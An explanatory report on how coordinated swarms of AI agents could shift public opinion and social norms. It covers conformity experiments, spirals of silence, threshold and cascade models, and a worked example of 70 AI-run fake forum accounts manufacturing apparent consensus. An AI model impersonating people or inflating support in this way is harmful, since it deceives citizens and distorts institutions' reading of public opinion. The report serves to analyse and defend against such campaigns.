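# How large numbers of AI agents could change public opinion, social norms and institutions

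## What a coordinated group of AI agents is, and what a social norm is

AI agents are programs that use a language model, the kind of system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, to pursue a goal over many steps. They can run social media accounts, write to officials, sign petitions and keep up conversations with strangers for weeks. One person can run large numbers of them cheaply, so researchers have started to ask whether they could change what a society thinks, what it treats as normal and how its institutions make decisions. These researchers draw on work on propaganda and fake accounts, and on the study of social norms, the informal rules that people follow because they believe others follow or approve of them.

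Suppose a town's online forum has 200 members, and 70 new accounts join over a month. Each has a name, a street and a history of small talk. A group of AI agents runs all 70 for one resident, who has given them the task of making it normal to let dogs run loose in the town park. The agents now run about a quarter of the accounts (70 of 270). If each account posts four times as often as the average original member, the agents write 58% of the posts, and anyone who skims the forum will read more from them than from the neighbours.

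### Agents, operators and coordination

There is no standard definition of "AI agent". *Defining AI Agents* (Lassiter and Bent, 2026) quotes OpenAI's description of systems that "independently accomplish tasks on your behalf" and a definition from Anthropic that stresses a language model's control over its own steps and tools. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 30 prominent products, included only systems that can take a broad goal, make at least three tool calls on their own (requests to other software, such as a browser or a mail program) and change things outside the chat window. The definition that matters for public influence is similar. An AI agent is a program built on a language model that pursues a goal over many steps, with memory and the ability to act through software. A program that reads a forum each morning, picks a thread and replies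 under the same name as the day before is an agent in this sense, but a chatbot that drafts one post on request is not.

The operator is whoever sets the objective of a group of agents, usually a person or an organisation but possibly another AI system. Agents coordinate when they adjust their actions to one another, or follow a common plan, to pursue a shared objective. In the forum, for example, one account complains about a fine for walking a dog off the lead, two others sympathise from different angles, and the remaining 67 stay out of the thread so that it does not look crowded.

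### Swarms and their older relatives

The usual name for such a group is a swarm. Schroeder, Cha and colleagues (2026), in *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy*, an article in the journal *Science*, define a malicious swarm as a set of AI-controlled agents with five properties, all of which the forum could display:

- It maintains persistent identities and memory. The account that grumbled about a fine in March brings it up again in May.
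- It coordinates toward shared objectives while varying tone and content. One account plays the nervous parent won over by a spaniel, another quotes bylaws.
- It adapts in real time to engagement, platform cues and human responses. If jokes collect more likes than arguments, more of the accounts start joking.
- It operates with minimal human oversight. The resident looks in once a week.
- It can deploy across platforms. The same personas turn up under articles in the local paper.

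None of the five mentions deception or harm, so a retailer's customer-service agents, each with a name and a memory, could meet them all. The 70 accounts are objectionable because the neighbours mistake them for other residents. The *Science* article comes close to this view when it accepts that personal AI tools, used "with clear disclosure and without impersonation", might widen civic engagement by helping people who lack time or fluency. Such openness takes a deliberate choice, since Staufer and colleagues found that most of the agents in their index do not disclose by default to users or third parties that they are AI.

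*Automated Disinformation and Malicious AI Swarms* (Schroeder, Lutscher and colleagues, 2026), a later paper with the same first author, revises the definition. It adds the objective of influence and replaces the requirement of working across platforms with collective agency, the group's capacity to divide tasks, share information and shift effort with less continuous human direction than older operations needed. It also treats the properties as matters of degree and sorts AI-enabled campaigns into levels. At the lowest level, people use a model to write or translate messages. At the next, many accounts keep distinct personas, but humans still largely direct them. Above that, agents adjust messages and targets under reduced supervision. At the highest level, which the paper treats as speculative, swarms revise their own intermediate goals. As of October 2026, Schroeder and colleagues saw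 no clear evidence of fully autonomous swarms running influence operations at scale.

They also warn against confusing coordination with autonomy, and the history of fake accounts supports this distinction. In a copy-paste botnet, a script posts the same slogan from hundreds of accounts, which are perfectly coordinated but have no autonomy. The repetition pushes content up a platform's rankings, but it also exposes the botnet. In a troll farm, paid staff play invented people. They can hold a real conversation, but they need wages and work at human speed. Schroeder and colleagues illustrate these limits in *Science* with the Russian Internet Research Agency's 2016 operation on Twitter.

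Kunst, Bierwiaczonek and colleagues (2026), in *Puppets or partners?*, sort campaigns by whether real people are behind the accounts and whether those people write their own words. One category is a hybrid they call cyborg propaganda, in which a central hub generates messages and real citizens post them under their own names. The grid puts a swarm and a crude botnet in the same category (invented people, automatic text), which limits its use for this report. Distinguishing them requires another column for how the campaign responds to its readers.

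| | Who appears to speak | Who writes the text | Response to readers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copy-paste botnet | Invented people | A script, the same for all accounts | Almost none |
| Troll farm | Invented people | Paid staff | Staff reply, at human speed |
| AI swarm | Invented people | Language models, differently for each account | Continuous, with little human help |
| Cyborg propaganda | Real people | A central model, in each person's style | The hub adjusts its instructions |
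| Citizens openly using AI assistants | Real people | Each person, with a model's help | Each person decides |

### Three sources of mass influence

The forum's 70 agents have one operator, as the word "campaign" suggests. But agents can also push a public in one direction without anyone telling them to.

Imagine instead that 70 dog owners each have an agent told only to speak up for dogs. The agents coordinate among themselves by reading one another's posts and dividing up the work, though none of the owners asked them to. Orlando, Saeedi and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent Coordinated Behaviors in Networked LLM Agents*, use networks of language-model agents to model how such coordination could arise in information operations. In practice, it may be hard to distinguish agents that coordinate themselves from agents that are centrally directed. Schroeder and colleagues expect groups that mix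 command with what they call "hive" behaviour, in which thousands of personas adapt locally and synchronise with a central node only occasionally. Such groups might develop their own norms and abandon constraints that their designers built in. The word "coordination" can also be too broad. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) puts collusion, network effects and emergent agency under separate headings.

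Agents may also act alike without any contact, because they run on the same model. Nearly all the products that Staufer and colleagues indexed rely on GPT, Claude or Gemini models. If ten thousand people in different towns ask their assistants to draft a comment on loose dogs, and the underlying model leans slightly one way, the drafts will tend to lean that way too, even though nobody planned it.

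Removing one element at a time helps tell the three apart. A directed campaign loses its goal without the operator's instruction. Coordination among agents breaks down if they can no longer read one another's posts, though each agent may carry on alone. Similarity that comes from a shared model persists through both changes and fades only when people switch to different models.

Methods for detecting coordinated accounts generally look for activity so similar that the accounts are statistically unlikely to be independent. Similarity is weaker evidence of a campaign when accounts use the same AI model, because they can resemble one another without a common plan. These methods can also miss a coordinated swarm that varies its content enough for its accounts to look independent.

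### Some hard cases

Suppose 800 members of a trade union use an AI assistant to write letters to a minister about pensions. If the union openly called for the letters, and each member read and signed one, this is not a swarm, because the people are real and they do agree. The minister would be right to think that 800 people hold the view, but could wrongly assume that each of them came up with a separate argument for it.

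Kunst and colleagues, who take the comparison with unions seriously, locate the deception in cyborg propaganda in exactly this area. The audience is wrong about the source and independence of the apparent sentiment, and right that the posters are human. They set four conditions under which pooled, AI-written speech could count as empowerment:

- poorly funded groups can use the tools on much the same terms as rich ones;
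- participants can see who directs and pays for the message;
- participants can substantially alter the text;
- the organiser is identifiable and has the same disclosure duties as other political actors.

An open union should easily meet most of these four conditions, while the commercial platforms examined in the paper fail all of them, according to its assessment. The conditions protect participants and rival groups better than they protect the minister, who benefits mainly from the organiser's duty to disclose.

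If the union's app imitated each member's writing style so that the letters would not look like a union campaign, the union would be running cyborg propaganda, even though every signature was genuine. If the union had never called for letters and 800 members had happened to use the same assistant, the letters would be similar because they came from the same model, and there would be no organiser.

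If the resident in the forum example read and approved every post before it went up, this would be an AI-assisted operation but not a swarm under the October definition, because a human would still make the decisions. The 200 members would see the same posts. Human approval therefore hardly changes the effect on one forum, but it greatly limits how many forums one operator can work in at once.

### Attitudes, conduct and norms

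"Influence" can refer to a change in someone's private attitude, expressed opinion or behaviour. An attitude is a favourable or unfavourable feeling toward something. For example, a resident's private attitude is how she feels about loose dogs when nobody is asking, her expressed opinion is what she tells others, and her behaviour is what she does with her own dog.

The owners' habit of meeting in the park at eight o'clock is a convention, a rule that people follow only because they benefit from doing what others do. Eight is better than nine only because the others come at eight. Ye and Zino (2024), in *Data-informed modeling of the formation, persistence, and evolution of social norms*, give the choice between a handshake and a bow as another example. They point out that other kinds of social norms often rest on actual or potential punishment for people who deviate. Cialdini, Reno and Kallgren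 (1990), in *A Focus Theory of Normative Conduct*, distinguish descriptive norms, which are what most people do, from injunctive norms, which are what most people approve or disapprove of.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Norms* (2011) sets out a stricter account by the philosopher Cristina Bicchieri. On her view, people prefer to follow a social norm only if they believe that enough others follow it and that enough others expect them to follow it. How many is "enough" differs from person to person. A convention needs only the first belief, because matching what others do is already in everyone's interest. Keeping a dog on the lead also depends on the second belief. If every other dog is on a lead, an owner may be even more tempted to let hers run, but she doesn't because she thinks her neighbours expect her to keep it on the lead.

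A norm forms only when people hold both beliefs, but it can collapse if they lose either. It is therefore easier for an operator to wear away the lead norm than to establish it.

A perceived norm is what a person believes others do or approve of. This belief can be badly wrong. According to *Norm Perception as a Vehicle for Social Change* (Tankard and Paluck, 2016), perceptions rarely match actual rates of behaviour. An institutional norm is how an organisation weighs evidence, voices and requests in practice. The town's parks office may give forty emails more weight than a warden's report, or less, even if no bylaw mentions either practice.

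All of these can change separately in the same park. A resident whose child gets knocked over turns against loose dogs but tells nobody, so only her attitude has changed. Her neighbour praises loose dogs at a barbecue to keep the peace, which changes his stated opinion but not his mind or his habits. An owner with a broken lead lets his dog run loose for a week, which changes only his behaviour. In winter the eight o'clock meeting moves to nine, which changes a convention. New families arrive with dogs and the share of dogs off the lead doubles, so the descriptive norm shifts although no established resident behaves differently. After a bad accident most people come to disapprove of a practice but continue it, which changes the injunctive norm. The 70 agents join the forum, and residents start to believe, wrongly, that their neighbours approve. A new manager at the parks office begins counting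 emails, which changes how the institution works. They are not fully independent, because a group's actual norms consist of what its members do and approve of, and cannot shift unless some members change or the membership does.

Field studies show some of these separations. Cialdini and colleagues left handbills on the windscreens of cars in a hospital garage and watched what 139 returning visitors did. When the floor was already covered in litter, 41% threw the handbill down, compared with 11% when it was clean. If visitors had just seen someone else drop a handbill, which drew their eyes to the floor, the figures were 54% on the littered floor and 6% on the clean one. Disapproval of littering is strong and widespread, and nothing in the garage changed that, but visitors' behaviour varied with the visible evidence of what others had done.

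People's beliefs about what others think can also differ from what people privately think. In a 1972 study described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, every landlord interviewed said he would rent to an unmarried couple, yet the landlords guessed that only half of other landlords would. Tankard and Paluck studied both private opinions and perceived norms around the US Supreme Court's June 2015 ruling for same-sex marriage. In a controlled experiment before the decision, telling people that a favourable ruling was likely shifted both their attitudes and their perception of the norm. The Association for Psychological Science's *Supreme Court Ruling on Gay Marriage Changed Perception of Norms* reports a narrower effect from the ruling itself. People who answered the same questions before and after it came to see more public support for same-sex marriage, but their own opinions did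 not reliably change, so a poll that asked only for private opinions would have missed the shift.

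## How apparent agreement changes what people say and do

A resident who opens the forum and finds twenty accounts in favour of loose dogs may go along with them because she supposes that twenty people know something she doesn't, perhaps that the dogs are better behaved than she thought. Psychologists call it informational influence when people treat the views of others as evidence. It changes what she believes, so it would also show in a secret ballot. Or she may be sure they are wrong but go along because she doesn't want to be the killjoy. This is normative influence, in which people go along to be accepted or to avoid rejection, and it can change what she says in front of others without changing her belief.

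### Experiments with majorities

In the best-known experiments on conformity, which the psychologist Solomon Asch began publishing in 1951, a volunteer sat in a room with seven to nine people who were secretly working for him. Everyone looked at a line on a card and said aloud which of three other lines matched it. The correct answer was obvious, but on 12 of the 18 rounds the others all gave the same wrong answer. Volunteers repeated it on about 32% of those rounds, according to *LLMs Trust Their Own* (2026). Another 37 people wrote down their answers without hearing anyone else's and made errors less than 0.7% of the time, according to *A Primer on Ethics in Mathematics* (2026). Lee and Lee (2026) report in *Understanding Compliance and Conversion Dynamics in Multi-Agent Collectives* that about three-quarters of the volunteers conformed at least once.

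The volunteers could see the right answer, so they probably conformed more from a wish to fit in than from trust in other people's eyesight, though the design does not cleanly separate the two. The pressure peaked with a majority of about three and weakened when even one other person gave the correct answer. This suggests that an operator gains more from making sure nobody in a thread disagrees than from adding a fortieth voice. *LLMs Trust Their Own* describes a 1990 version of the experiment in which public conformity reached 58% when the majority belonged to the volunteer's own group and only 8% when it belonged to another. The 70 agents would therefore probably win more public agreement by posing as neighbours.

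*A phenomenon of AI-conformity* (Venerina, Koch and colleagues, 2026), a study from Moscow, compared people's public and private answers to moral dilemmas, such as whether to sacrifice one person to save several. Volunteers joined a video call with six hired participants, who on 12 of 18 dilemmas all gave an answer that most people in a control group had rejected. Each volunteer answered aloud, after most of the others, and then filled in a private form. The spoken answer differed from the private one in 56% of cases. One volunteer later mentioned "fear of judgement". The sample was modest (165 people across four groups), but the size of the gap suggests that much of the agreement was insincere.

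Online, people often see majority opinion only as a vote count. Muchnik, Aral and Taylor (2013), in *Social influence bias*, ran a five-month experiment on a news site that resembled Reddit, where readers vote comments up or down. They randomly gave some of 101,281 comments one fake up-vote on posting, gave others a fake down-vote, and left the rest alone. The next reader to see a comment with a fake up-vote was 32% more likely to vote it up than the next reader of an untouched comment. The advantage grew, and these comments ended with ratings 25% higher on average, as MIT News reported. Fake down-votes also attracted more down-votes, but other readers more than offset these with up-votes.

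Informational influence seems the more likely explanation here, because nobody was present to disapprove of a reader who voted the other way. Part of the effect came from attention, since altered comments drew more voters as well as changing how people voted. The herding appeared in politics, culture and business, but not in economics, IT or general news. The experiment measured ratings of comments, and a reader can up-vote a comment without changing her mind about its subject. Still, the ratings influence what later readers believe the community thinks. An operator who controls many votes would do better to up-vote allies than to down-vote opponents.

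### How a majority falls silent

People who hide their views to fit in also mislead one another. In pluralistic ignorance, most people privately reject a norm but wrongly think that most others accept it. The landlords in the 1972 study came close to this when they underestimated one another's tolerance. People keep such errors going through what the economist Timur Kuran calls preference falsification, misrepresenting in public what they want because of perceived social pressure. In the 1970s the German pollster Elisabeth Noelle-Neumann described how the error can grow through a process she called the spiral of silence. People watch which opinions seem to be gaining ground, and those who feel outnumbered speak less because they fear isolation. Their side then looks smaller than it is, so more of them stop speaking.

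The forum example shows how a false majority could start such a spiral. Suppose that 120 of the 200 members want dogs kept on leads, 80 do not, and everyone says what they think. The 80 will always speak. Of the 120, 70 are comfortable speaking only while at least half of those speaking agree with them, 30 need at least a third to agree, and 20 will always speak. Then the 70 agents arrive and side with the 80.

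| | Voices for leads | Voices for loose dogs | Share for leads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the agents | 120 | 80 | 60% |
| Agents join | 120 | 150 | 44% |
| Members who need half fall silent | 50 | 150 | 25% |
| Members who need a third fall silent | 20 | 150 | 12% |
| Moderators delete the agents | 20 | 80 | 20% |

No argument has persuaded anyone. All 120 still want dogs on leads, and a private poll would find the same 60% as before. The last row is more worrying because members stay silent after the agents are gone. Once 100 members have stopped speaking, the remaining residents keep the forum lopsided on their own, and 20% visible support is too little to bring anybody back.

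A published ballot could undo this in an evening. If the parks office announced a result of 120 to 80, and members went by that figure instead of by the forum, each of the 100 silent members would see enough others on their side to speak again. A norm that rests on pluralistic ignorance can collapse suddenly because people only have to learn what others already think, which is faster than changing their minds. In Kuran's explanation of the fall of Eastern Europe's communist governments in 1989, citizens had hidden their discontent from one another as well as from the police, so the governments looked stable until a few open protests made it safer for others to join (the next section covers such chain reactions).

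The announcement has to be public. If each member got a private letter saying what the others want, she could still fear that the others don't know each other's views and would disapprove of her. Revealing members' views also weakens a norm only if it lacks real support. If 180 members truly favoured leads, a ballot would strengthen the rule.

The table assumes that people react sharply to being outnumbered. Studies of the spiral of silence have generally found a weaker link between feeling outnumbered and keeping quiet, so few real forums would go silent as predictably as this one. People also get their idea of local opinion from the park itself, family and the pub. The danger is greatest on subjects that neighbours rarely discuss face to face, where the forum may be their only evidence of what others think.

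### What a thousand voices are worth

So far the residents have kept their own opinions. But synthetic consensus, where many voices seem to agree but actually come from one source, can also change the opinions of people who reason carefully.

It is usually sensible to give weight to numbers. If 1,000 people estimate the length of a bridge and their errors are independent, the errors largely cancel and the average is much better than a typical guess. Schroeder and colleagues point out in *Science* that this "wisdom of crowds" depends on independence, and warn that citizens may overestimate how much an artificial consensus tells them. A standard formula from statistics gives the size of the mistake. Suppose that n voices are equally accurate, each with an error of variance s² (a measure of how widely the errors spread), and that the errors of any two voices have correlation r. When r is 0 the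 errors are unrelated, and when r is 1 they are identical. The average of the n voices then has an error with variance

s² × (1 + (n − 1)r) / n

The average of m fully independent voices would have variance s²/m. Setting the two equal shows how many independent voices the n are worth:

m = n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

For 1,000 voices with a correlation of 0.1, the denominator is 1 + 999 × 0.1 = 100.9, and m is about 9.9. Even with this fairly weak correlation, the thousand voices carry only about as much information as ten independent ones. Adding more voices provides little more information, because m can never exceed 1/r, which is 10 in this case. A reader who assumes the voices are independent will also think their average is about ten times as precise as it is, because the correlation multiplies the margin of error by the square root of 100.9.

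A reader can correctly calculate how much weight to give many accounts that agree and still be misled, because she can see how many there are but has to guess how correlated their errors are. A swarm of AI agents that varies its wording makes that correlation look lower than it is, and people who consult the same AI model may share its errors without knowing it.

The formula overstates how much a swarm should sway a reader, because it assumes that every speaker is at least trying to be right. Suppose a reader thinks there is a 50% chance that dog bites in the park fell last year, and that honest residents are right about such things 60% of the time. Hearing the claim from one honest resident should raise her estimate to 60%, and hearing it from ten independent ones should raise it to about 98%. If ten accounts are all repeating the same honest neighbour, her estimate should rise only to 60%.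 If the ten accounts belong to an operator who would have posted the claim whether or not it was true, her estimate should stay at 50%.

On the question of what the neighbours want, the error is cruder. The reader is counting people, and 70 of them don't exist.

### Three AI agents against one person

Lee and Lee tested what agreement among AI agents does to people's judgement. They recruited 127 adults in the United Kingdom and the United States, each of whom discussed two statements in a group chat with three agents that ran on OpenAI's GPT-4o model. One statement was factual, such as "Koalas belong to the bear family", and half of these were false. The other was a matter of values, such as whether customers must always leave a tip. Participants rated their opinion from −50 to +50 and their confidence from 0 to 100 before the chat and after each of four rounds. Lee and Lee assigned them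 at random to one of three conditions:

| Condition | What the agents did | Changed sides at least once, factual | Changed sides at least once, values |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority (41 people) | All three opposed the participant throughout | 46% | 12% |
| Minority (43 people) | One opposed, two agreed | 26% | 9% |
| Shifting majority (43 people) | One opposed at first; the others joined it in rounds three and four | 37% | 9% |

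On factual statements, a united majority of agents moved people furthest from their starting point. In every round, people in this condition had moved 0.68 to 1.06 standard deviations further than those in the shifting-majority condition, a medium to large difference. The difference from the minority condition was clear in the last two rounds. But people did not reliably move towards the agents. In the majority condition, 24% moved against their original view at every measurement, 17% became more convinced of it each time, and the rest went back and forth. The differences between conditions in how many people changed sides could be due to chance. Some participants found the agreement reassuring, while others thought it looked "coordinated or scripted" and resisted.

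Results for confidence were mixed too. By the end, people who had watched the agents come round one by one had gained more confidence on factual statements than people who faced a lone dissenter. In a shorter workshop paper on the same experiment, *Multi-Agent Consensus as a Cognitive Bias Trigger in Human-AI Interaction* (2026), Lee and Lee write that majority consensus "inflates confidence", which is a stronger claim than the full results support. In the middle rounds, confidence swung more, up or down, in the majority condition than in the minority condition, but the majority group's average gain did not differ reliably from that of either other group. The experiment also had no group without agents, so it cannot show how far people would have moved by thinking again on their own.

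On value statements, opinions and confidence hardly differed between the three conditions. Lee and Lee suggest that people use consensus as a shortcut to accuracy when a question has a right answer, and rely on personal taste when it does not. This result may not extend to social norms, even though whether dogs should run loose is a question of values. A participant who disagrees with three chatbots about tipping does not risk offending neighbours, so the study barely tested the wish for acceptance. A perceived norm is also a factual belief. "Most people here are fine with loose dogs" is true or false, and agreement seems to influence people on factual statements, though Lee and Lee did not test statements about what most people think.

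### Do people discount artificial voices?

People might ignore voices they know or suspect to be artificial, and there is good evidence that they like and trust such voices less. *Is This Book AI-Generated?* (2026) cites a set of 13 preregistered experiments, with more than 3,000 participants, in which disclosing the use of AI reduced trust. In *A field experiment of social influence and behavioral contagion with bots*, Oda, Makovi and colleagues (2026) gave awards to Reddit users from one account that was plainly a bot and another that looked human. Recipients were less likely to write back to the bot, and neither account's awards made them more active. However, the experiment tested the effect of a single friendly gesture, not the effect of a crowd.

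Venerina and colleagues also replaced their six hired participants with a single supposed AI. When it gave only its answers, people tended to dismiss it as undertrained, and their spoken and private answers differed in under 1% of cases. One participant said, "A crowd might judge me", but saw no such risk from the AI. When the AI added brief reasons, spoken and private answers still differed in only 2.6% of cases. The paper reports that the AI with reasons swayed people about as much as the human majority did, but this comparison is hard to interpret because the index behind it, as described, counts closeness to the control group's answers as conformity. The evidence is stronger for the narrower finding that people seldom pretend to agree with a single AI when they know it is one.

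People can trust a source less without being less influenced by it. In *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (2026), 2,610 people talked to the same flattering chatbot, most of them under one of several warning banners. The banners changed what people thought of the chatbot but did not reduce its effect on them. *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects* (2025) reports the same result for policy arguments. In *LLM-Based Bot Broadens the Range of Arguments in Online Discussions* (2025), an AI label did not significantly change the number of distinct arguments a bot prompted people to raise. In these cases people could judge what a single source said on its merits. But a crowd's influence comes partly from its size, which should count for little once everyone knows that one person can create any number of agents.

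Agreement among AI agents seems to influence people even when the agents are not independent. For *Multi-Agents are Social Groups* (2024), researchers told 93 people that they would discuss self-driving cars and violent video games with one, three or five AI agents. The arguments were the same regardless of the number of agents. When the agents disagreed with a participant, three agents shifted opinions by about half a point on a six-point scale, while a single agent had no such effect. Five did not do significantly better than one, possibly because people started to push back. The share who reported feeling pressure to agree rose from 3% with one agent to 12% with three and 20% with five. One participant compared the agents to a high school clique. Yet people with more agents did not report finding them more informative, which suggests that they felt outnumbered even though they understood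 the agents were not independent.

Tsuchiya and Baba (2026) also found signs of the informational route in *More Isn't Always Better*. Their participants predicted people's incomes, criminal reoffending and dating choices, saw advice from one, three or five AI models, and could then revise their answers. The number of models mattered little, but unanimity had a large effect. On the income task, people who disagreed with a panel of three switched to its answer 84% of the time when it was unanimous and 44% when it was split. When they were right and the panel's majority was wrong, they kept their answer 60% of the time if the panel was split and 21% if it was unanimous. Tsuchiya and Baba did not assign unanimity at random, so the unanimous cases may have differed in other ways, but the same pattern appeared in all three tasks.

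Experiments with robots have also had mixed results. *When AI Gets Persuaded, Humans Follow* (2025) describes one Asch-style study in which people did not conform to a group of robots and another in which they did. The objection is generally strongest when people know they are dealing with a single machine and it gives no reasons, and weakest when several machines agree on a question with a right answer. None of these experiments hid many agents in a real community, where people would have less reason to discount them.

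General suspicion helps people less than knowing which accounts are fake. *Is This Book AI-Generated?* notes that the trust penalty for AI-written text appears when readers believe that some of the content is artificial and some is not. A resident who starts to doubt every unfamiliar account will also doubt the neighbours who share her view, and may feel even more alone. Even if she identifies all 70 agents, she may keep quiet because she thinks her neighbours still believe the agents are people.

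## How behaviour spreads from person to person

Each resident who gives in to the 70 agents adds to the pressure on the next resident. Her neighbours know her, so she may be more convincing than any agent. Researchers have mostly studied such chain reactions with simple mathematical models. These show how one or two agents could change the behaviour of a whole crowd and why they usually wouldn't.

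### A crowd of 100

Granovetter (1978), in *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior*, gave each member of an imaginary crowd a threshold for joining a riot, which is the number or share of others who must join before that person will. He meant the reasoning to apply to any yes-or-no choice whose advantages and drawbacks depend on how many others make the same choice, which would include signing a public petition.

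Suppose each of 100 dog owners will sign a petition once a certain number of others have signed, and these thresholds run from 0, 1, 2 and so on up to 99. The owner with threshold 0 signs first, then the owner with threshold 1, then the owner with threshold 2, until all 100 have signed. If the owner with threshold 1 is replaced by another with threshold 2, only the first owner signs, because nobody else will sign after just one person has. Granovetter remarks that newspapers would describe the first crowd as radicals and the second as solid citizens watching a lone troublemaker, although the two crowds are almost identical.

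Then an operator adds one AI agent, which signs under an invented name whatever the others do.

| Signatures | Original crowd | One threshold raised from 1 to 2 | Raised threshold, plus one agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| After one round | 2 | 1 | 4 |
| After two rounds | 3 | 1 | 6 |
| At the end | 100 | 1 | 101 (100 people and the agent) |

Adding one agent rescues the petition if owners respond to the number of signatures. If they respond to the percentage instead, the petition stalls, because two signatures among 101 are 1.98%, just below the 2% the next owners need before they sign. With a second agent, the petition would succeed.

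Granovetter's general rule is short. If r(t) is the share of the crowd that has acted by round t, and F(x) is the share whose thresholds are x or lower, then

r(t + 1) = F(r(t))

and the process stops once F(r) = r. He applied it to a crowd whose thresholds follow a bell curve around an average of 25. When the standard deviation (a measure of how much the thresholds vary) is below about 12.2, no more than about six people act. Just above that value, nearly everyone does. The average owner is equally willing in both cases.

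A small intervention has a large effect only where it bridges a gap that would otherwise stop a behaviour from spreading. Suppose each owner signs once a certain number of others have signed, and that this threshold runs from 0 to 9 for the first ten owners but is 30 for the next. Adding 19 agents' signatures would persuade no one else to sign, while adding 20 may lead everyone else to. An operator cannot see people's thresholds, but one who can run agents cheaply could try a few dozen in every town without knowing in advance where that will be enough.

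The example also assumes that everyone sees and responds to everyone else, and that people act exactly when their threshold is met. Granovetter relaxed the first assumption by letting friends count for more than strangers. In most of his simulations, the crowd in which all 100 people had acted then usually stopped after one. The outcome also depends on who turns up. If each crowd of 100 is drawn at random from a city with evenly spread thresholds, 37% of crowds contain nobody with threshold 0. Another 14% contain one such person but nobody with threshold 1. An AI agent could act first in a crowd that has nobody with threshold 0, but the spread might still stop at the next missing threshold.

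Macy and Evtushenko (2020), in *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior II*, relaxed the second assumption. They simulated crowds of 100 drawn from Granovetter's bell curve at its critical point. When people stuck strictly to their thresholds, about a quarter of the crowds reached almost full participation and the rest failed. When people sometimes acted too early or too late, with an average error rate of about 3%, every crowd reached full participation within 25 rounds. Crowds of 1,000 took ten rounds, while groups of ten remained unpredictable. So in a large and fairly willing public, somebody will probably start things off without an operator's help, and a single agent is more likely to be decisive in a small group.

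### Copying people who may know better

Granovetter took thresholds as given. *A Theory of Fads, Fashion, Custom, and Cultural Change as Informational Cascades* (Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch, 1992) showed how rational people with no wish to conform could still copy one another. In an information cascade, each person does best by copying the people before her, whatever her own information suggests.

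Suppose residents decide one at a time whether to hire a new dog trainer, who is equally likely to be good or bad. Each resident has a private hint that is right 75% of the time, and can see what earlier residents chose but not their hints. The trainer is in fact bad.

| Resident | Private hint | Reasoning | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | Good | She has only her hint | Hires |
| Second | Good | The first resident's hint must have been good, and so is hers (a bad hint would have cancelled it out, and she would have tossed a coin) | Hires |
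| Third | Bad | Two people hired him. Even allowing for a coin toss, there is a 58% chance that he is good | Hires |
| Fourth | Bad | The third resident would have hired him whatever her hint, so her choice adds no information | Hires |
| Fifth and later | Mostly bad | The same as the fourth | Hire |

Most of the hints are correct, but nobody after the second resident acts on them. With hints this accurate, the paper's formula gives a bad trainer about a 19% chance of ending up with everyone as a customer. If he invents the first customer and residents believe it, his chance rises to about 70% by the same reasoning. With two invented customers he is certain to succeed, because the first real resident is already in the third resident's position, so inventing more would make no difference. Two invented customers would not help if they arrived after two real residents had turned him down, since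 later residents would dismiss the invented customers' choices as mistakes. The practice long predates AI. *Irrational herding persists in human-bot interactions*, a 2025 study, gives the example of claques, people hired to applaud or heckle in theatres.

Cascades are also easy to break. The hundredth customer's choice is no more informative than the third's, so one modest piece of public news can outweigh all of them. Bikhchandani and colleagues describe a New Mexico village where the share of growers planting a hybrid corn rose from nothing in 1945 to 60% in 1947, then fell to 3% in 1949 after the villagers decided that the corn tasted worse. An operator who started a cascade with invented customers could lose it just as quickly if somebody revealed that the customers were fake.

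Real people copy less than the theory predicts. Van de Rijt (2019), in *Self-Correcting Dynamics in Social Influence Processes*, points out that a false lead lasts only if the next person chooses the leading option at least as often as earlier people did. He reanalysed six earlier studies and found that people generally chose it less often than that. In a laboratory game much like the trainer example, participants who saw that about 90% of earlier guesses were wrong made the wrong guess 77% of the time. When about 64% of earlier guesses were wrong, they made the wrong guess 57% of the time. The wrong majority therefore shrinks as more people guess. Van de Rijt also ran longer chains of choices on seven new questions, and each time the option that people preferred when choosing alone eventually won.

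In *Leading the Herd Astray*, Salganik and Watts (2008) reversed the popularity ranking of songs in an online music market with 12,207 participants. For most songs, the false popularity became real over time. But among later participants, the best song, which they had moved to the bottom of the list, had overtaken the worst song.

Norms probably have less of this protection than songs do. Van de Rijt limits his claim to cases where unpopular options stay visible, lose no value by being unpopular and bring no punishment. A song sounds the same however many people like it, but a convention like the eight o'clock meeting is useful only if others keep it. Neighbours may also punish a dog owner who breaks a rule about leads.

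### One contact or several

In simple contagion, contact with one person is enough to pass something on. A cold can spread this way, and so can news that the park will close on Monday. In complex contagion, a person adopts a behaviour only after seeing several others adopt it. Letting a dog off the lead in front of neighbours who might object probably spreads this way.

News and risky behaviours spread best through different networks. News spreads fastest through acquaintances who connect separate circles, since close friends mostly tell one another what they already know. But repeated exposure helps a risky behaviour spread. If a resident's friends also know one another, the behaviour can spread among them and reach her through several of them.

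Centola (2010), in *The Spread of Behavior in an Online Social Network Experiment*, tested how the structure of a network affects the spread of behaviour. He recruited 1,528 people from health websites and gave each of them six or eight anonymous "health buddies". He ran six trials, each with two networks of 98 to 144 people. In one network, buddies tended to have other buddies in common. In the other, he rewired the ties at random but kept the number per person the same. Whenever a participant registered for a new health forum, an email invited their buddies to join.

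The behaviour reached an average of 54% of people in the clustered networks and 38% in the random ones, and it spread more than four times as fast in the clustered networks. A second invitation from a different buddy made people significantly more likely to register. A third had a smaller effect, and further ones had no detectable effect, though few people received that many. Fewer than 15% of those who joined after one invitation ever returned to the forum, compared with more than 30% after two and 40% after three. Registering was easy and the buddies were strangers, so the experiment did not test Centola's expectations that harder behaviours would need more reinforcement and that friendship would strengthen the effect.

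This suggests why several accounts that seem independent can spread a behaviour when one account that posts often cannot. If one account praises loose dogs fifty times, a reader who counts supporters still counts one person. Three accounts that each mention it once look like three people who made up their minds separately, and the reader can expect not to be alone if a neighbour complains. Centola's evidence for this is indirect. Each buddy's registration triggered only one invitation, so he compared invitations from several buddies with a single invitation from one, but not with repeated invitations from the same buddy.

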